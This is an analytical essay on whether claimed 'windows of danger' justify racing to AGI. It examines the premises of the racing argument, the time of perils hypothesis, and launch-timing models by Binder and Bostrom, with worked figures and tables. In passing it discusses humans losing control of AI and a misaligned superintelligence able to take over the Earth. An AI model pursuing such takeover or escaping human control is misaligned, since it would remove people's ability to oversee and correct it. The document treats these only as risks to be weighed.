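# Windows of Danger and the Case for Racing to AGI

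## Window claims and how they lead to racing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all of them. Several companies are trying to build both, and some people who want them to hurry argue that the present is a brief and unusually dangerous period, and that delay makes it worse. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made a version of this argument in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026. He wrote that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is very valuable. He called the present a "critical period" in which export controls on chips were holding back foreign laboratories, and he warned that any policy slowing American releases, "even by a month", could put American leadership at risk. He thought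 falling behind would almost certainly be a larger and longer-lasting security problem than any particular problem AI causes along the way.

The American government talks in much the same way. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, because the Chinese would not; if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Days later, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. He was speaking two days after the heads of three AI companies had asked the industry to slow down (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). Bessent and Trump are defending racing, which means developing AI faster than one otherwise would, and accepting more risk, in order to arrive before a rival. The alternative is usually called pacing, which means deliberately limiting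 the speed of development, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

As of December 2026, American companies lead and Chinese ones follow some months behind. In April Bessent put the gap at three to six months, according to Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. In October the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro reached a score on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index that an OpenAI model had first passed six months earlier, as a commenter noted in reply to *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026). The American advantage in compute, the chips that train and run AI, is much wider, at about nine to one according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). AI has also begun to speed up AI research. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and two days later that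 an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. That same week, Axios reported, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

### The parts of a window claim

A window claim holds that a danger or an opportunity lasts only for a limited period, so people must act before or during it. A complete window claim has four parts: what is in danger, when the danger starts, when it ends, and what ends it. In his passage on American leadership, Zuckerberg gives only the first two, saying that this leadership is in danger now. He doesn't say when the danger will end or what would end it, so a reader in 2030 could not tell from the passage whether haste was still needed.

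Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) comes nearer to a full claim. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that what is at stake is whether democracies or authoritarian governments set the rules for AI. The window runs from 2026, which Anthropic thinks people will probably remember as America's "breakaway opportunity", to 2028, by which time it expects AI to be able to transform economies and militaries. The window could close in two ways. The United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls and stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the output of American ones, or it could fail to act and Chinese laboratories would catch up.

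Even when a date is precise, readers need to check what it refers to. Bessent also said in April that AI was "a year, maybe 18 months" away from starting to define daily life much more broadly. Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans* presented the figure as a "countdown" and then described a race with "an extremely short window", so a reader could easily and wrongly conclude that the Treasury Secretary had given a date for the end of the race.

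Window claims come in several kinds. In a window of vulnerability, a phrase from the Cold War, one side believes it is open to attack or coercion until it catches up. In a window of opportunity, one side has an advantage that it expects to lose. The same situation can be both. For example, an American lead that may not last is an opportunity for the United States and a vulnerability for China. Other window claims concern all of humanity. The best known is the "time of perils", the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives this period. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

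### Two arguments for speed

One argument for speed starts from a danger that everybody shares until superintelligence removes it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient will probably survive any given day, but the small daily risks add up. The operation could kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, the patient would live many more years in better health. The daily risk corresponds to background risk, which some authors call "state risk" and which accumulates with every year humanity stays in its present condition. The risk of surgery corresponds to transition risk, the one-off risk of passing from the present condition to a world with superintelligence. Waiting may bring a more skilful surgeon, or in the case of AI better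 safety research, but it also prolongs exposure to the background risk.

Bostrom's results depend on his counting only the interests of people already alive. Much of the danger he lists is ordinary mortality, the 170,000 deaths each day from disease, ageing and other causes. Someone mainly concerned with existential risk cannot adopt his results directly, because a failed AI transition might end humanity and deaths from old age do not. He also says that his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy.

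In the other argument, the danger is that a worse country or company will build AGI before a better one does. For American advocates, the worse country is usually China. The order matters so much to them because they think the winner gets a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) traces how believers derive this advantage from a small head start. On this view, AI takes over AI research, so whoever has the best AI also improves fastest, and the gap widens without further effort. The leader then applies its AI to weapons, perhaps to cyberattacks or missile defences that would cancel an opponent's nuclear deterrent. All of this assumes that the leader can control what it has built. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more cautious version of the argument in Situational Awareness'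 *The Free World Must Prevail*, where he wants democracies to have a lead that gives them a "margin of error" in the volatile period around superintelligence.

People often run the two arguments together. Zuckerberg's essay for Meta contains both, since he expects superintelligence to make most of the world's software verifiably secure and also wants America to get there ahead of its rivals. But suppose the United States and China both slowed down by the same amount. The argument from rivalry gives no reason to object, because the same side would still arrive first, whereas under the argument from shared exposure every extra year prolongs the danger. If a Chinese laboratory instead built a safe superintelligence next year, someone worried about shared exposure should be relieved, while someone worried about rivalry would see the feared outcome. The arguments also support different policies.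 Export controls, which are central to Anthropic's programme, help one side by holding back the other, but a person who cares only about shared exposure has an obvious reason to object to slowing down a developer who might have ended the danger.

A person can believe that time is short without favoring a race. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall (2025), who once worked in the Pentagon, gave America perhaps 1,000 days, which would end in early 2028. He distinguished a contest with China for economic and military supremacy from a race toward superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". He warned that "conflating these races invites catastrophe". He wants to win the contest with China through tighter export controls and faster military use of AI, but for superintelligence he wants a treaty with Beijing.

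### The premises of the racing argument

Something has to be added to a window claim, then, before it supports racing. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* picks out one hidden premise in the usual argument about China, namely that an AI technology able to give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage is possible at all. The full list is longer:

1. The danger is real and dated: it exists now, or will exist by some stated time.
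2. The danger ends, or becomes very small, if we get through the period.
3. Speed shortens the period, or wins a lead that slower work would not.
4. The lead is decisive, or its holder can spend it on safety.
5. The rival is close and will not stop.
6. Racing does not itself create a greater danger.

The argument from shared exposure uses premises 1, 2, 3 and 6, and does not depend on there being a rival. It fails if any of the four is false. If the danger has not yet begun, there is nothing yet for haste to protect people from. If the danger continues after superintelligence arrives, for example because new weapons appear as fast as new defences, humanity will have taken the transition risk without removing the background risk. If hurrying brings forward only an unsafe system, and a safe one arrives no sooner, the dangerous period is no shorter. And if hurrying adds more to the transition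 risk than it takes off the background risk, waiting would be safer.

The argument from rivalry depends on premises 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6. It also depends on premise 2 when its advocates promise that the danger will end once their side has won. Anthropic makes no such promise. It objects to the word "race" because the competition has no finish line after which one side has conclusively won. This is compatible with its claim that there is a window of opportunity, because the chance to build a lead can close while the competition continues. But if the competition has no end, a country needs an advantage it can sustain for decades, and it has much less reason to accept extra risk to reach one milestone early.

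Zuckerberg's own evidence raises a doubt about premise 3. If companies absorb each other's innovations within months, a leader who speeds up may speed up the followers too, so that everyone reaches AGI earlier and the gap barely changes. On premise 4, *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* challenges advocates of racing to explain what the United States would gain by reaching AGI a year or two before China if it then stood by while China caught up. An answer has to name a use for the lead. The leader could use it to dominate the rival, or to slow down and make its own systems safer, but each month spent on safety uses up a month of the lead, which then can't be used to dominate the rival.

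Without a close and determined rival (premise 5), there is time to be careful. Zuckerberg partly concedes that when American laboratories are more than a few months ahead, taking longer over new risks may lead to safer results. China may also be more willing to slow down than Bessent's remark suggests. On 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said that the two had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, pairs this with an article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, which warned that an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing improvement of AI by AI, could threaten human survival. The article did not call for slowing down, though, and the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

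The argument can fail on premise 6 even if the other five premises hold. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) names three dangers of racing: the rival may win anyway, the race may start a war, and humans may lose control of the AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that racing cuts the chance of a rival's victory from 30 to 20 per cent and raises the chance of losing control from 10 to 15 per cent. Leaving war aside, racing is then worthwhile only if losing control would be less than twice as bad as the rival's victory. Many people who take seriously the risk that losing control would cause human extinction would deny that it is. Zuckerberg makes this kind of comparison when he judges that falling behind outweighs any specific risk of AI development, but he offers no figures for it.

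People often confuse preventive war with pre-emption. Preventive war means going to war now for fear of being weaker later, when no attack is imminent. Pre-emption means striking first because one thinks the other side is about to attack. (In formal models of races, it means moving first to deny the rival the prize.) Beall warned of a growing temptation to "preemptive war" as governments grasp what AGI could mean. Bombing a rival's data centres to stop it from reaching AGI would normally be preventive, since the attacker fears what the rival will be able to do later. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research. They think the risk would rise if one side's AI were visibly in the middle of an intelligence explosion. The attacker would then be acting on a window claim of its own and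 on premise 4, since a state will risk more to prevent a rival's lead if that lead looks more decisive.

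## The time of perils: high risk now, low risk later

The argument from shared exposure works only if the danger ends once humanity gets through the present period. The best-known reason to expect this is the time of perils hypothesis, which is older than the race to build AGI. Its first advocates were thinking mostly of other technologies.

### Why Sagan, Parfit and Ord expected the danger to pass

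The astronomer Carl Sagan named the time of perils in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). He thought the few centuries centred on the reader's own year were extraordinary because humans had become the first species on Earth able to wipe itself out and the first able to travel to other planets. He guessed that on many worlds a civilisation might discover science and quickly gain the power to destroy itself. Some civilisations would then "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and come through safely, while others would perish.

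Sagan hoped for restraint, but he relied mainly on settling other worlds, since a species living on several planets would survive a catastrophe on any one of them. He thought giving up dangerous technology would not work. Envy and competition would soon bring the technology back unless a powerful elite suppressed it, and a simpler society would be helpless against an approaching asteroid.

The philosopher Derek Parfit (2011) wrote in *On What Matters* that "we live during the hinge of history." He thought that if people acted wisely in the next few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and its descendants could spread through the galaxy. In a later volume of the book, Parfit (2017) added that spreading out could end the risks altogether. He gave little argument for these claims. William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, found only one, from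 a talk Parfit gave in 2015, where he said that a large asteroid could end human history, so people need to start living elsewhere.

David Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) reports that the astronomer Martin Rees gave a 50 per cent chance of civilisational collapse by 2100, and that the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe by then at one in six. These estimates measure different things, since a civilisation can collapse and recover. Neither figure shows whether the following centuries will be safer. Ord thinks they will be because he sees humanity as an agent still in its infancy, which may acquire prudence, patience and solidarity as it grows up.

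Sagan and Parfit were writing about a timescale of centuries, not the months that Zuckerberg and Bessent talk about, so a reader could accept everything in Parfit's passage and still have no reason to prefer AGI in 2027 to AGI in 2035.

### Thorstad's model

Thorstad asks how valuable it is to reduce existential risk this century. Building on work by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, he begins with a model in which every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20 per cent per century and 999 centuries' worth if it is 0.1 per cent.

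Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. If f is a tenth, a risk of 20 per cent becomes 18. The benefit is f × v, or a tenth of a century's value in this example, whether the original risk was high or low. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut is more likely to save humanity, but humanity's expected future is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. So people who think that risk is high and will stay high have no grounds for calling its reduction this century overwhelmingly important. Assuming that later centuries will be better than this one helps their case less than one might expect. If value grows with the square of time, the same 10 per cent cut is worth 4.5 centuries at a risk of 20 per cent, and almost 50,000 at a risk of 0.2 per cent.

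The time of perils hypothesis changes the result. The high risk r now lasts for N centuries, after which it drops to a lower level, r_l, and stays there. Write V_SAFE for the value of the future once humanity has reached safety, which is v(1 − r_l)/r_l. Cutting this century's risk by the fraction f is then worth:

f v [1 − (1 − r)^N] + r (1 − r)^(N−1) f V_SAFE

The first term is the benefit within the perilous period and cannot exceed f × v. The second term matters much more. In it, r × f is how much the action raises the chance of surviving this century, (1 − r)^(N−1) is the chance of surviving the remaining perilous centuries, and V_SAFE is what humanity gains by surviving the whole period.

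Take a risk of 20 per cent, a cut of one tenth, two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.1 per cent. The action raises the chance of surviving this century by 2 percentage points. Humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the next one, and the safe future is worth 999 centuries. Multiplying these gives 15.98, and the first term adds 0.04, so the action is worth about 16 centuries. (The prose of Thorstad's paper, and of its later version, *High risk, low reward*, puts this case at 160, but that figure belongs to a later risk of 0.01 per cent, as the formula and the table in both versions confirm.)

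| Risk per century after the perils | 2 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 50 perilous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The entries give the value of the action in centuries. If the perils last for 50 centuries, humanity has only about one chance in 70,000 of reaching safety, so it hardly matters how good the safe future would be. If they last for two centuries but the later risk is 1 per cent, the safe future shrinks from 999 centuries to 99, and the action loses nine tenths of its value. *High risk, low reward* compares humanity to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of one weekend and a long life to follow. That person should spend heavily on surviving the weekend. If the same daily odds lasted a year, the person would almost certainly die anyway, and would do better to enjoy the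 time left.

Believers in the time of perils have two good replies. First, the model holds the later risk constant, which makes extinction practically certain in the end. If the risk kept falling instead, the safe future could be worth far more than 999 centuries. Second, people don't have to be sure of the favourable case. Someone who gives the bottom-left entry in the table only a 10 per cent chance still gets an expected 16 centuries from that possibility alone. Their priorities then depend on a future they think will probably not happen, which some people find reasonable and others fanatical.

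### Wisdom, wealth and space

In the example that gave 16 centuries, risk has to fall two-hundredfold after just two centuries. Thorstad examines three possible causes of such a fall.

One possible reason for risk to fall later is that humanity will grow wiser, as Ord hopes. Thorstad objects that Ord does not explain why humanity would become so much wiser, or how this would reduce risk so much. He tests the idea by considering greater unity. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's people began to act on behalf of all humanity, it would be looking after twenty times as many people, and so would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. Thorstad thinks this is far too little to produce the required fall in risk. The comparison is loose, because twenty times the concern could reduce risk by more than a factor of twenty, or by much less. But it is fair to ask Ord for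 a mechanism, and a general hope that civilisations mature does not provide one.

Growing wealth is a more promising reason to expect risk to fall. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later argued for an American lead in AI, proposed in 2020 that as people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Risk might rise for a time and then fall towards zero. *High risk, low reward* ranks this among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but raises several difficulties. Aschenbrenner's model ties risk to consumption, whereas the dangers that worry people most, such as engineered diseases and misaligned AI, come from new technology. Safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also steer them towards it. Safety is also a global public good, so each country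 would rather let others pay for it.

Sagan and Parfit hoped that settling space would make humanity safer. Settlements on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at about one in 10,000 per century, so removing them would barely change his total risk estimate of one in six. The larger dangers could spread to the settlements. Thorstad doubts that a misaligned superintelligence able to take over the Earth would leave nearby colonists alone. Colonies around distant stars might have years of warning, since nothing travels faster than light, but establishing them would take many millennia, and a wait that long would put humanity in the right-hand column of the table.

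### Superintelligence as the end of the danger

Thorstad's list leaves out the candidate that matters most for racing, the idea that AI could end the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. He mentions this idea in a footnote but sets it aside because it raises too many questions for one paper. His case against the hypothesis therefore doesn't address the defence that advocates of racing would want to make.

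The case for racing depends on superintelligence ending the time of perils, because the other ways out give little reason to hurry towards AGI. Nobody expects humanity to grow wise or settle the galaxy by 2030. Superintelligence might arrive by then, which would make the perilous period very short, and it might be powerful enough to make the later risk very low. The large values in the table depend on both conditions. One existential-risk researcher quoted in *Charting the precipice* (Bernard, 2023) expects the extinction rate to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, partly because aligned AI "blocks threats from misaligned AI (and many other things)".

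Bernard, writing for the research group Rethink Priorities, sets out what this would involve. The AI would have to be able to deal with every other existential risk. For engineered pandemics, either defence must become at least as easy as attack, or the AI must stop people from using the weapons, which might take more surveillance than the public would tolerate. The AI would have to prevent anyone from later building a dangerous misaligned AI, and stay aligned itself through every new version. If it simply did what its operators wanted, no one with destructive aims could ever be allowed to control it. It would also have to recognise dangers that nobody has yet imagined, in time to stop them. People have been slow to do this. Sagan points out that nuclear weapons were invented in 1945, but scientists understood the global consequences of nuclear war only in 1983. A superintelligence might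 be much quicker, but new technologies might also arrive much faster.

The reduction in risk also has to last. Suppose that superintelligence brought the risk down to 0.1 per cent for ten centuries, after which it returned to 20 per cent. The action that was worth 16 centuries in the earlier example would then be worth about a quarter of a century. The hypothesis therefore requires the risk to stay low for longer than a thousand years.

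The full argument that Bernard examines has 18 premises, including some about ethics and the value of the future. If all were necessary and independent, and each had a 75 per cent chance of being true, the argument would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of holding. He rightly warns against taking such figures seriously, because the premises are connected. For example, an AI able to prevent pandemics would probably also be good at stopping rival AIs.

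Superintelligence could also make the later period more dangerous. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the scientist Michael Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", simple instructions that a small group could follow cheaply to cause a catastrophe. He thinks people will probably discover some if present institutions continue, and that superintelligence will make this happen sooner. In his view, even a perfectly obedient system would be dangerous because of the power it would give to a user such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that tried to obtain weapons of mass destruction. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he adds that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

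Nielsen does not argue in detail that people will find such recipes, because he thinks that argument would dwarf the rest of his essay. He also accepts that much depends on the order in which technologies arrive, since a missile shield built before the missiles is very different from one built afterwards. Optimists can therefore hope that superintelligence will produce the defences first. But for them to be right, those defences would have to stop every such recipe for something like a thousand centuries.

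Advocates of speed also have to be careful with Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk, because misaligned AI accounts for about one in ten, or roughly three fifths of the total. That share is transition risk, and the rest is background risk that superintelligence could remove. Citing the whole one in six as a reason to hurry is like counting the risk of the operation as part of the risk of the disease in Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery.

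### Whether anyone should expect to live at the hinge

Some philosophers doubt the hypothesis for the more general reason that it would be a remarkable coincidence to be alive at the most important moment in history. Sagan had already responded to a version of this doubt from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Gott assumed that we do not live at a special time and concluded, with 97.5 per cent confidence in each limit, that humans would last at least another 12 years and no more than another 8 million. Sagan replied that we know more about our time than Gott assumed. Humans can now destroy themselves and can also begin to leave the Earth, so he argued that their short-term prospects are worse than Gott calculated and their long-term prospects are better.

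MacAskill made the doubt more precise. He measures a time's influence by how much good, in expectation, someone can do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time instead of investing them. He then considers the claim that we are among the very most influential of an astronomical number of people who will ever live. He argues that, before looking at any evidence, each of us should reason as if picked at random from all those people. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row. Even if only a hundred trillion are to come, it is one in a hundred million. To raise that chance to one in ten, evidence would have to favour the claim by a factor of about ten million, whereas a well-run medical trial that just reaches the usual standard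 of significance provides a factor of about three.

We can rightly believe very improbable things, such as the exact order of a shuffled pack of cards that we have just seen dealt. MacAskill compares the hinge claim, that we live at the most important time in history, to a pack dealt in perfect order, which should make us suspect that nobody shuffled it. We should likewise suspect a mistake in the hinge claim, because people easily exaggerate the importance of whatever is happening around them. MacAskill cites Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states quickly because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

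MacAskill also argues from past trends. A well-educated European in 1600 knew nothing of most existential risks and held moral views that we now find appalling, so that person would have done better to pass resources on to us. Our successors will probably know more than we do. If so, they would probably also make better decisions about superintelligence, which is a reason to leave irreversible choices to them where possible.

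MacAskill thinks the present is unusual. One reason is that economic growth cannot continue at anything like its present rate for 10,000 years. Even at 2 per cent a year, the economy would by then be 10^19 times its present size for every atom in the galaxy. A period of such rapid change is more likely than most to include the invention of a decisive technology. But he points out that this period could last for the next few centuries or millennia, which gives little reason to pick the present century.

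Ord responded to an earlier draft by proposing a different starting probability, based on a standard statistical rule called a Jeffreys prior. MacAskill rejects it because it depends heavily on which group of people one compares, and because it would have implied that the most influential people had very probably already lived.

Andreas Mogensen (2022) gave a more damaging reply in *The hinge of history hypothesis*. MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that a vast number of people will live after us, but Parfit called this the hinge of history partly because humanity might not survive it. If we knew that MacAskill's version was true, we would know that humanity would survive, and preventing extinction would not be urgent. Mogensen therefore allows for the possibility that the future is short. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last.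 If it is, a million people make up one in 7,700 of everyone still to live, so the overall chance of being among the million most influential is at least a tenth of that, or one in 77,000. This is some thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's one in a million trillion. MacAskill should have averaged 1/N over the possible sizes of the future population, N, instead of dividing one by the average size.

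This defends the belief that we may be unusually influential, but it does less to support the time of perils hypothesis. Nearly all of the added probability comes from futures in which humanity dies out soon, whereas the hypothesis matters to its advocates because of the futures in which humanity survives. In an earlier paper, *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen (2019) argued that the more convinced we are of our own importance, the more we should expect an early end. Suppose that either 100 billion or 100 trillion people will ever live, and that the 10 billion alive during the time of perils are the most important in either case. They would make up a tenth of the smaller population and one in 10,000 of the larger. Someone who began with only 5 per cent confidence in the smaller population, and then learned that they were one of these important people, should become about 98 per cent confident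 in it. Mogensen suggests that we could avoid this conclusion by becoming much less confident that we can affect the long-run future at all.

These arguments show that the hinge claim needs strong evidence, but they don't count especially against the second half of the time of perils hypothesis, that risk will later fall. Our species has lasted about 3,000 centuries, which would have been practically impossible with a 20 per cent risk of extinction in each. If the risk is that high today, it must have risen recently. Someone who accepts that sudden rise has no obvious reason to find a later fall much more surprising than a permanently high risk. Which of the two happens depends on how future technologies behave, and there is little evidence for either.

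### Why the hypothesis does not settle how fast to go

If the time of perils hypothesis is true and superintelligence is the way out, surviving the period is enormously valuable, but it does not follow that anyone should hurry. The action in Thorstad's example lowers the risk in a century without changing the length of the perilous period. Racing aims to shorten the period and may raise the risk in the meantime.

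If the time of perils lasts two centuries and each carries a 20 per cent risk, humanity has a 64 per cent chance of reaching safety. Shortening it to one century at the same risk would raise that chance to 80 per cent. But if hurrying raised the risk in that century to 36 per cent, the chance would fall back to 64 per cent, and at any higher risk the slower route would be safer.

Recklessness also does more harm when the future is more valuable. If safety is worth 999 centuries, each percentage point in the chance of reaching it is worth about ten centuries. In this model, the only harm from delay is the risk humanity runs while waiting, so someone who fully accepts the hypothesis should be willing to wait a long time for a small improvement in the odds, as long as waiting is not too dangerous.

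## Whether moving faster reduces total risk

In 2021 Binder proposed a minimal model of when to launch a superintelligence, which Bostrom credits in his own paper on timing. The model compares the benefit of further safety research with the background risk to humanity in the meantime. The calculated waiting time depends heavily on whose deaths one is trying to prevent.

### The best moment to launch

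Suppose that a single decision-maker can launch a superintelligence at any time. Until then, humanity faces a background risk of h per year, so its chance of surviving for t years is exp(−ht). The launch causes extinction with probability p(t), and if it goes well the danger is over. The overall chance of survival is:

exp(−ht) × (1 − p(t))

Safety research lowers the transition risk at a steady rate g, so that p(t) = p0 exp(−gt), where p0 is the risk of launching today. Each further year of waiting takes away a fraction h of humanity's chance of survival. It also lowers p by about gp, which raises the chance of a successful launch by a fraction gp/(1 − p). Waiting pays for as long as the gain is larger than the loss, so the best moment to launch is when the two are equal:

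p/(1 − p) = h/g

This happens when p has fallen to h/(h + g). If the risk is already below that level, the best moment is now.

Suppose that the transition risk is 20 per cent today, that safety progress reduces it by 10 per cent a year, and that only extinction counts. Suppose also that the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, slightly more than Ord's estimates imply for all dangers other than misaligned AI. The decision-maker should then wait 30 years to launch, until the transition risk has fallen to about 1 per cent. Waiting raises humanity's chance of survival from 80 per cent to 96 per cent.

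Now suppose that the ordinary deaths of living people count too. The average person alive today has roughly 40 years left, so about 2.5 per cent of them die each year, which is 25 times the background risk in the first case. With h at 2.5 per cent, the threshold is exactly 20 per cent and there is no reason to wait at all. A small correction is needed because people would still die after a successful launch. Bostrom assumes that the death rate would fall to 1 in 1,400 a year, about that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. If m0 is the death rate before the launch and m1 the rate after it, the threshold becomes (m0 − m1)/(m0 + g), or about 19 per cent, and the best wait is three or four months. (Bostrom gets eight months, because he treats the 10 per cent as a yearly fall and not as a continuous rate, which makes safety progress slightly faster.)

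| Background risk per year | Transition risk at which to launch | Wait, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 53 years |
| 0.1% | 1% | 30 years |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 14 years |
| 1% | 9.1% | 8 years |
| 2.5% | 20% | none |

Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous AI is and how fast safety research is going, and still disagree by 30 years about when to launch, because one counts deaths from cancer and old age and the other counts only extinction. For people who count only extinction, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gives the rough rule that delay tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the other risks together.

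Slower safety progress can call for either a longer wait or none at all. If only extinction counts, the best wait is 9 years when safety improves by 50 per cent a year and 79 years when it improves by 1 per cent. But if it improves by less than 0.4 per cent a year, the best choice is to launch immediately, since waiting achieves almost nothing. In this model, someone who thinks alignment research is hopeless should want to launch now, even at terrible odds, because a constant background risk eventually makes extinction certain. That conclusion is a good reason to doubt the model's assumption that only superintelligence can ever reduce the background risk.

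### Bostrom's case for a fast approach and a short pause

Bostrom's February 2026 paper works through the second kind of case in detail. He compares developing superintelligence to heart surgery instead of using the more common comparison to Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play roulette is safe, while people who forgo superintelligence will still die.

Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. This threshold is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year assumption. Bostrom calculates that it would be 33 per cent if superintelligence extended the average remaining life to only 60 years.

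When he allows for waiting, the results support more caution. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety improves by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is about nine years. It rises to eleven if people discount future years by 3 per cent a year, and falls to under seven if life after the launch is also twice as good. If he then assumes that each additional year of life matters somewhat less than the one before, the best wait rises to a little over eight years. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, none of these changes makes the best wait longer than three years.

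Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. In Phase 1, before AGI exists, researchers make only moderate progress because they have to work without the system that matters most. Once they have it, they can test it directly and use it in their research. He therefore expects a burst of progress lasting weeks or months (Phase 2a), about a year of fairly fast progress (2b), several years at roughly the Phase 1 rate (2c), and very slow progress after that (2d). For many initial levels of risk, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to hurry through Phase 1, pause for between a few months and a few years, and then launch.

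The lengths of these pauses mostly follow from the phase lengths he chose. In his main scenarios, Phase 2a lasts 3.6 months and Phase 2b ends after 1.3 years, and most of the recommended pauses are one of those two lengths. The early burst is also smaller than it sounds, because at his rates of 70 and then 25 per cent a year, the two fast phases together cut the risk roughly in half. Someone who began with a 50 per cent risk, skipped Phase 1 and paused for 1.3 years would launch with about a 26 per cent chance of killing everyone.

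In another version, the decision-maker doesn't know how dangerous the system is and learns from safety tests. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 per cent. As Bostrom says, testing only helps if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

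He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. It could push research underground or into less cooperative countries, and an exemption for national security could push it into the military. A short moratorium might become a permanent ban, or require enforcement that made the world more totalitarian. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, since that needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that current leads last only a few months. If competitors arrive at almost the same time, racing could therefore get developers to AGI quickly without the pause that is supposed to follow.

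### Objections to counting only living people

Bostrom also posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, where many commenters objected to its moral starting point. Jan Kulveit pointed out that besides long, good lives for themselves, people want their children to be happy and the world to go on. Oliver Habryka argued that if earlier generations had followed the paper's reasoning, they would have gambled humanity's future on very slim chances of immortality.

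One commenter measured how much this matters by rerunning the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. Starting from a 20 per cent risk and 10 per cent annual progress, the wait grows from eight months to eleven years. These people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 per cent to about 6. This is the most damaging of the objections, because it leaves Bostrom's assumptions about AI alone and changes only a little of the ethics. (The same commenter found a mistake in the paper's main table, where a wait of 31.4 years appears as 14.3.)

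The commenter who reran the model also pointed out that its simplest version treats a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone as no worse than killing 97 per cent of people for certain and giving the rest 1,400 years each. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, and the first is arguably worse, since it would probably leave no one to rebuild. Bostrom replied that he had not meant to show that such a risk was acceptable, only that life expectancy still rises at any risk below that level. His later versions of the model partly account for people's reluctance to gamble.

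In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here would be that we should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from a particular moral view. Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should take such a step without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom does not mention consent. The comparison with surgery makes the omission more noticeable, because surgeons normally ask for the patient's consent.

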